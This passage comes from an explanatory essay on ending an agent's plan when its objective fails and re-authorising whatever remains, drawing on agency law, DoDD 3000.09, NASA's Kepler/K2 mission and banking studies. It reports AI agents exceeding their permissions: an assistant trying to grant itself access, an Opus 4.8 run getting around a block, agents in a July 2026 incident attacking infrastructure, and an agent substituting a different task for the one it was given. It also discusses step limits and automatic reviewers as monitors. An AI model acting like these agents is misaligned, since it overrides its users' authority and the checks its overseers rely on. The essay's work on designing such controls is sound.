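None of these limits works well. A limit low enough to prevent most of the unsafe behaviour also ends half of the ordinary work, and raising it enough to let that work finish leaves most of the unsafe behaviour in place. Jha and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. It probably understates how much ordinary work a limit would end, because it leaves out runs in which an agent met an error and needed extra steps to handle it properly. It may also understate how well a carefully chosen limit could work, because it applies the same number to every task and harness, although some harnesses take far more steps than others for the same job.

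The value of a step limit depends on how often tasks run into errors. Suppose that 5% of tasks run into an error, that 65% of those lead to unsafe behaviour, and that every other task would succeed. In 1,000 tasks, a ten-step limit would prevent six or seven unsafe runs and cut off about 100 good ones. If half of all tasks ran into an error, the same limit would prevent about 65 unsafe runs and cut off about 72 good ones. A tight limit therefore makes more sense for an agent working with unreliable websites than for one tidying files on a well-kept computer.

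A step limit does less harm to a good run if reaching it pauses the run instead of ending it. The harness can show the user what the agent has done and ask whether to allow ten more steps, so a good run loses a few minutes instead of its result. But users who are asked too often may start approving without reading, and nobody is available to answer when an agent works overnight.

The error itself might be a better trigger. In the Cornell experiments, unsafe behaviour was common after an error and almost absent without one, so a harness could check for messages such as "file not found" or "permission denied". It could allow one retry in case the fault was temporary, then require the agent to report before trying any other route. This would leave long runs without errors alone, but it would interrupt some agents that could have solved the problem harmlessly, for example by correcting a misspelt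 file name. Jha and colleagues tested only step limits, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

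## Stopping the plan and re-authorising what remains

A termination condition ends work under the original plan, but the money, staff and permissions are still there the next morning. The team whose blood test proved impossible has 2 million left, and the agent with no file to summarise has a browser and an email tool. There is a short argument that neither may use them for something else without asking:

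- The approval covered each planned action only as a means to the primary objective.
- That objective is now out of reach.
- So the approval no longer covers those actions, except for closing actions.

Closing actions are an exception because a project needs them however it ends. A funder that pays a laboratory to handle infected blood has also agreed that someone will dispose of it safely.

On this argument, a remaining action has lost its approval, but that matters only if the action needs approval. The team can still discuss an archive of cattle blood, and the agent can still mention in its report that the suppliers publish their accounts. They do need permission to spend other people's money, use access someone has lent them, or put others at risk.

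### Approvals with several purposes

Approvers often want some of a plan's actions for reasons other than its main result. Suppose the funder of the blood test also asked for a map of infection on the forty farms and set aside 400,000 for it. The team can still make the map, so the approval still covers a sampling trip for that purpose and 400,000 of the remaining 2 million. The other 1.6 million no longer has a purpose.

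More often, an application lists several benefits without a price for each. If the map is worth 200,000 to the funder and the sampling trip costs 300,000, the funder would welcome the map as a by-product of the test but wouldn't pay for the trip just to get it. A funder can prevent this confusion by stating in advance which objectives it would fund on their own, and for how much. If it hasn't, the team should ask, because the team is likely to overestimate what the funder would pay for.

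The team might also deny that the objective is out of reach. If someone discovered another chemical marker, an approval for "a blood test for this disease" might cover a second attempt, but an approval for "a test based on this marker" would not. An objective as broad as "better animal health" can hardly fail, so the argument would never apply. The relevant objective is the one the funder compared with other uses of its money.

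A harder objection is that people often act without permission when they are fairly sure they would get it. Someone sent out for strawberries may come back with raspberries because the shop had no strawberries, and few friends would complain. The guess is reasonable because raspberries are cheap and close to what the friend wanted. Spending the money on a cake would be less reasonable, and borrowing the friend's car to try a shop in the next town would be much less so.

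### What agency law requires

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has a rule for such guesses. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises American law, and courts often follow it, though it is not legislation. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends, without anyone having to revoke it, either as agreed with the principal (the person the agent acts for) or when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent".

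This rule is weaker than the argument above. It removes authority only when the agent should expect a refusal, so the person who bought the raspberries might still have it. But under section 2.01, an agent also needs to reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the action, and has authority only while it believes this. The user with the two o'clock meeting has given no sign that she wants anyone to write to her suppliers, so a human assistant would lack authority to do it, even if the user was later pleased.

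A principal may grant a power that cannot be revoked, as when a borrower lets a lender sell a property if the loan goes unpaid. Under section 3.13, even this kind of power ends if some event makes it illegal or impossible to carry out. Authority can also end because the task has succeeded. LegalMatch's *Termination of an Agency Relationship* explains that an estate agent's authority to sell a home ends once the home has sold, and that either side can ask in writing to extend the relationship.

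Section 8.06 of the Restatement also provides a useful standard for giving permission again. It lets a principal consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, such as using the principal's property for the agent's own purposes. The consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the decision. It must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. By that standard, a funder has not properly approved a blood archive if nobody told it that the blood test had failed.

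Outsiders do not automatically learn that an agent's authority has ended. Under section 3.11, they can go on relying on the agent's apparent authority until it is no longer reasonable to believe the agent is still authorised. If a project has ordered goods through the same buyer for three years, telling the suppliers that he no longer buys for it is therefore part of closing the project.

These rules don't apply directly to software. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Claudia Koon Ghee Wee, an independent researcher on AI governance, cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who takes the same view of today's AI agents and classes them as instruments. The rules are still a good model for setting an AI agent's permissions, because they were written for assistants who discover things their employers don't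 yet know.

### The rule for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires testing and training that give enough confidence that an autonomous weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more input from its operator before continuing. The 2012 version had a similar rule that mentioned only the time limit.

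This rule is stricter than the lapse-of-authority argument in one respect. The weapon's permission to strike ends at the time limit even if the target is still there and the weapon can still hit it, because the commander judged the risk to everyone nearby for a particular time and place. The operator's input also has to be a real decision. In the Opus 4.8 run described earlier, the harness supplied an automatic instruction to continue, which would not satisfy a rule like this one.

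The directive's wording may already have changed. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the president ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Targeting doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision approved in April foresees systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. If people no longer start each action, a rule about when the machine must stop and ask becomes more important. The directive sets requirements for design and testing, so it cannot show how reliably any weapon would stop.

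### The Kepler telescope

NASA launched the Kepler space telescope in March 2009 to find out how common Earth-sized planets are around other stars. Kepler pointed at a single patch of sky and recorded the brightness of more than 150,000 stars, because a star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it. A planet the size of Earth dims a star like the Sun by less than 0.01%, so the telescope had to keep extremely still. It had four spinning wheels to steady it and needed three of them to work.

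One of Kepler's wheels failed in July 2012 and another in May 2013. By then Kepler had completed its original three-and-a-half-year mission, and NASA had extended it to collect the additional data needed to find planets with orbits as long as Earth's. The second failure ended the extended mission, but NASA already had a large part of what it had paid for.

The telescope entered safe mode, and controllers then moved it to a resting position that used very little fuel. They tried to revive the wheels over the summer. On 2 August NASA invited astronomers to suggest what a telescope with two working wheels could do, and on 15 August it announced it had given up on a full repair. Astronomers sent in 42 proposals.

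The engineers found that sunlight could substitute for the missing wheel. If Kepler pointed along the plane of its orbit, sunlight pressed evenly on both sides of it, and the two remaining wheels and the thrusters could keep it steady. But it would have to turn to a new patch of sky about every 80 days to keep sunlight out of the telescope. A planet like Earth passes in front of its star only once a year, and detecting one takes about three years of watching the same star, so the new method could not meet the original objective.

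So the team proposed a different mission, called K2, to look for planets with short orbits and to study star clusters, exploding stars and other objects. The proposal entered NASA's 2014 senior review, in which teams compete for money to keep operating telescopes that have outlived their planned missions. NASA approved K2 that May and funded it for two years. NASA later extended the mission, which found more than 300 confirmed planets before the fuel ran out in October 2018.

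K2 cost little because the telescope was already in space, and past spending can legitimately count in this way. Nobody else could have bought or borrowed a telescope tens of millions of kilometres away, so K2 took only operating money from other projects, and the review compared K2 with other claims on that money. Kepler was also an easy case because the new mission put no outsiders at risk and a regular review already had the authority to refuse it.

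When the fuel ran out, controllers finished the shutdown by disabling the safety modes that could have turned systems back on, then switching off the transmitter. Developers whose harnesses restart stopped agents would benefit from a similar command to disable restarts.

### The procedure

For a project without a regular review, the same approach takes six steps:

1. **Declare the failure.** Someone with the authority to do so records the objective, the evidence and the date.
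2. **Freeze.** The team makes no new purchases or commitments, and stops using its permissions for the old plan.
3. **Perform the closing actions.**
4. **Report** to whoever approved the project, and to anyone outside it who needs to know.
5. **Propose each remaining action separately,** with its own purpose, cost, risks and termination condition.
6. **Decide.** If nobody approves a proposal, it does not go ahead.

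Freezing a plan can require further action to reach a stable state. A surgeon who finds that a tumour is inoperable still has to close the wound. An agent that stops while moving files between two folders may leave half of them in each. Teams that upgrade critical computer systems sometimes divide their plans into sections that each end at a stable point, so that they can wait there or return to it later. If they have to freeze the plan, they go to the nearest of these points.

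Closing actions need a strict definition, because a team that wants to continue can describe a lot of work as tidying up. It helps to ask whether someone would have to do the work even if nothing else were ever approved, and whether the work will end. Destroying the infected samples passes both tests, as does publishing the finding about the marker so that nobody else wastes money on it. Keeping the samples in freezers "for safety" fails the second, since the freezers need power and staff for as long as the samples exist.

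Some closing actions also destroy options. Once the team has burned the samples, nobody can approve archiving them. If the samples are safe in the freezer for another month, it makes sense to wait for the decision and set a date after which disposal goes ahead anyway. The team should not delay an action that reduces a present danger.

After the outage of July 2026, OpenAI took the software service offline, preserved the stored data, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the weakness to the company that makes the software. But testing resumed before the leaders of the response knew about the message board. People had fixed the equipment without first finding out why the agents had attacked it, which was the most important thing to know before allowing a restart.

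Separate proposals matter because a package can hide a bad idea. Suppose the cattle team has three:

| Remaining action | Cost | Expected value | Main risk | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood archive | 1,500,000 | 600,000 | Infection during sampling | Fewer than five research groups ask for samples in a year |
| Giving the data to another research group | 40,000 | 150,000 | Exposing which farms had the disease | The group has not accepted it by June |
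| Trying the equipment on another disease | 400,000 | 1,600,000 | Infection of laboratory staff | The first fifty samples show no signal |

Together, the remaining pieces of work cost 1.94 million and have an expected value of 2.35 million, so a funder might approve them all. But the archive alone is expected to lose 900,000. Dropping it raises the expected gain from 410,000 to 1.31 million, before allowing for the risks.

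### Who should decide

The person who approved the objective has the authority to approve a new one, but may also want to show that the first approval was sensible. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, looked for this motive in 132 California banks over nine years. When senior managers left, banks were more likely to set money aside for bad loans and to write them off. This fits the laboratory finding that people defend their own earlier choices.

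New managers were more willing to declare a failure, which is the step that the people responsible for a project find hardest. This does not prove that they judge loans better. A new manager has a selfish reason to admit every loss in her first year, because her predecessor gets the blame and later results look better by comparison. Banks may also replace managers because their loans are going bad.

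If a bank sends every doubtful loan to someone new, lenders may avoid reporting that a loan is doubtful. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, studied business lending at a bank where a worse risk rating could lead to closer monitoring or a different loan officer. Both measures reduced escalation once they began, but lenders seemed to avoid giving borrowers the rating that would trigger them. As a result, some of the loans that most needed a fresh review didn't get one.

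A manager who expects to lose her project if she admits a failure has the same reason to stay quiet. The remedy is probably to hold the review whether or not anyone admits a failure. NASA's senior review covers every telescope past its planned lifetime, so Kepler's team did not trigger it by giving up on the repair. A company can review all its projects on fixed dates, or have someone outside the team check a termination condition. It can also let the person who reports a failure help write the proposals for what comes next, while someone else decides on them.

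These studies concern loans that might still have been repaid. Nobody seems to have tested who is best at deciding how to reuse the money once the objective has definitely failed. A newcomer is less tempted to justify past decisions but may know too little to judge which remaining actions are worthwhile. That is a reason to have people who know the project propose actions and a newcomer decide among them. If an action could harm outsiders, someone involved in the decision should also be responsible for considering that harm, since the original funder may not.

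With an AI agent, the person to ask is usually the user, who can change the task but can't, for example, authorise the agent to read a colleague's private folder. GitLab's *Decide where human judgment stays* advises making one named person accountable for an agent's results, because a team or a role is too vague. Another agent's approval is valid only if a person gave that agent the authority to approve.

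### Permissions that end with the task

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on AI agents, which act very fast and for reasons that people cannot easily interpret. But Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software design, in which one program must ask another for whatever it needs, can control an AI agent in ways arguably stronger than those the law uses to discipline a human agent. An AI agent's key can be set to stop working at a given time, whereas an employee who has been told to stop keeps theirs until someone takes it back.

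Users often give agents far more access than a task requires. MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* reports that Amy Gleason, who runs the US DOGE Service, warned that an agent with a person's login may have all of that person's access, even if the person wants it to do only a few things. For the missing file, the user could instead give the agent permission, until half past one, to read two folders and send messages only to her.

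*A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes his team's test of an assistant that could file requests for access to documents and data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Instead of filing a request, the assistant tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had told it to.

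In Vuppala's design, the user's confirmation covers one request for one kind of access to one dashboard, and expires if the agent doesn't use it. A different dashboard needs a new confirmation. A separate service, not the agent, holds the credential that changes permissions, and it acts only after the right person has approved the request. If the agent tries to grant access itself, the application blocks the attempt and records it in a log that the agent cannot edit. The agent can then tell the user that it is waiting for approval, or suggest a backup approver if the company has named one. The design is sensible, but the article describes a single incident and doesn't measure how much the design helps.

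Helper agents need the same treatment. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a human agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The software equivalent is to derive each helper's permissions from those of the agent that started it, so that ending the task ends all of those permissions. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a similar Google DeepMind proposal, which would attach a statement of the permitted authority whenever an agent hands on part of its plan. Without something like this, a user could stop the main agent while six helpers kept searching for her file.

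An agent can also keep a permission after the safeguards that justified it are gone. Wee imagines an agent that may place orders of up to £50,000 with approved suppliers, and checks a live register before each one. An update makes the agent faster by replacing this check with stored approvals. Months later, with the same account and spending limit, it orders £40,000 of goods from a supplier that has since been removed from the register. Wee recommends a written record of the agent's purpose, limits and safeguards, with a named owner who must reconsider the permission whenever a change affects one of those safeguards.

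She also cites *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance published in 2026 by six cyber security agencies in five countries. In one of its examples, a company checks a purchasing agent's broad permissions only when it first introduces the agent, and an attacker later exploits them through a minor tool. Permissions with an expiry date would reduce the danger both in an attack like this and when an agent's task is blocked.

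### Approval when the task changes

Expiry dates don't help while the task is still running. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes requiring fresh authorisation from outside the agent whenever the task changes materially. An agent can keep a legitimate goal and still invent workarounds that exceed its authority, so Soto wants the surrounding system to decide whether a new action is allowed.

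This has an advantage over approving every step. Huang points out that a log could contain approvals for forty-seven reasonable operations but none for their combined result. The head of department who approved the cattle archive in five stages made this mistake on a project that involved no AI.

Material changes can be hard to recognise. Software can easily detect when an agent tries to use a new system, contact a new person or raise its own permissions, but it is much worse at detecting a change of purpose. The Cornell agent that analysed search-engine code in place of its missing data needed no new access. A second model could compare each step with the original request and might detect the substitution, but it would also make mistakes. Until someone measures how often it does, it would be safer to treat any error that blocks the agent's work as a possible material change.

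Developers already instruct their models to do something like this. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, has a rule about staying within the agreed scope. In its 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic warns them against talking themselves into finishing some version of a task when a test fails or they lack a permission. Anthropic adds that it is fine for them to simply report that they see no way to do the task, and much better than getting around a safeguard. These are good rules, but a model can break them. Opus 4.8, a Claude model, got around a block soon after the harness sent it an instruction to continue.

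OpenAI has tested whether its production instructions and checks would have prevented the July attack. In preliminary experiments, it ran the same kind of cyber test with the standing instructions and harness from either ChatGPT or Codex, its coding product. In both cases, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of the original level.

OpenAI also tried its automatic reviewer on records from the attack. The reviewer is a second model that checks an agent's request to do anything that needs extra permission, then either blocks the request or refers it to the user. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI checked.

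These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own products, and "can fall" may describe the best cases. It changed the instructions and the harness together, so the tests don't show which of them helped. Running the reviewer on old records shows what it would have flagged, but not what the agents would have tried next. In a large operation, even a hundredfold reduction can leave some break-ins. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would otherwise have broken in, ten still would, and in July one success was enough to attract hundreds of other agents. But those agents would also have had the stricter instructions, so the attack would probably have spread much less.

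### Delay and routine approval

Stopping the plan and re-authorising what remains takes time. Kepler's team waited nine months between the end of the repair effort and the approval of K2. They spent much of that time testing the new pointing method, so a faster decision would have been less informed. Waiting is more expensive for the cattle team. If its twelve staff cost 100,000 a month, a two-month wait would cost 200,000, which is more than the data transfer could gain.

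Organisations can shorten the wait for approval and still require a decision. In 2026 the US defence department, now called the Department of War, issued a memorandum to speed up approval of anti-drone systems. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as a risk in its own right and may give temporary or conditional approvals when tests show that the danger is low or manageable. They can't repeat a weapons safety review unless something material has changed. If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the applicant tells the office of the Secretary of War, and the application goes to someone senior rather than being approved automatically.

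A funder could do the same for small proposals by letting the head of department approve remaining actions costing up to 100,000 in total. The limit needs to cover the total because her existing limit of 400,000 at a time allowed the archive to grow to 1.5 million.

Asking people for too many approvals can be as bad as asking for none. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at the software company Basware describes people who face a few hundred recommendations before lunch, with no explanation of why they received them, and click through without reviewing any. He says a reviewer needs to know why a case has come to her, have time to examine it, and be free to refuse. This is one executive's opinion, and his company sells such systems, but a few hundred recommendations in a morning would leave only about a minute for each.

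Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent tasks a day, each with 20 steps. Approving every step, at ten seconds each, would take about 56 hours of work a day. If 5% of the tasks run into an error, reviewing only those, at three minutes each, would take two and a half hours. The reviewer would miss any problem that began without an error, so the harness would still have to block the most dangerous actions automatically.

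The user can also authorise a second task in advance. For the missing file, she might write, "If it isn't in either folder, tell me, then summarise the suppliers' published accounts. Spend no more than twenty minutes, and don't contact anyone else." The agent would then have permission for a second task with its own purpose and limits, and she wouldn't have to answer a message on her way to the meeting. Wee notes that the EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems that keep learning, which don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one.
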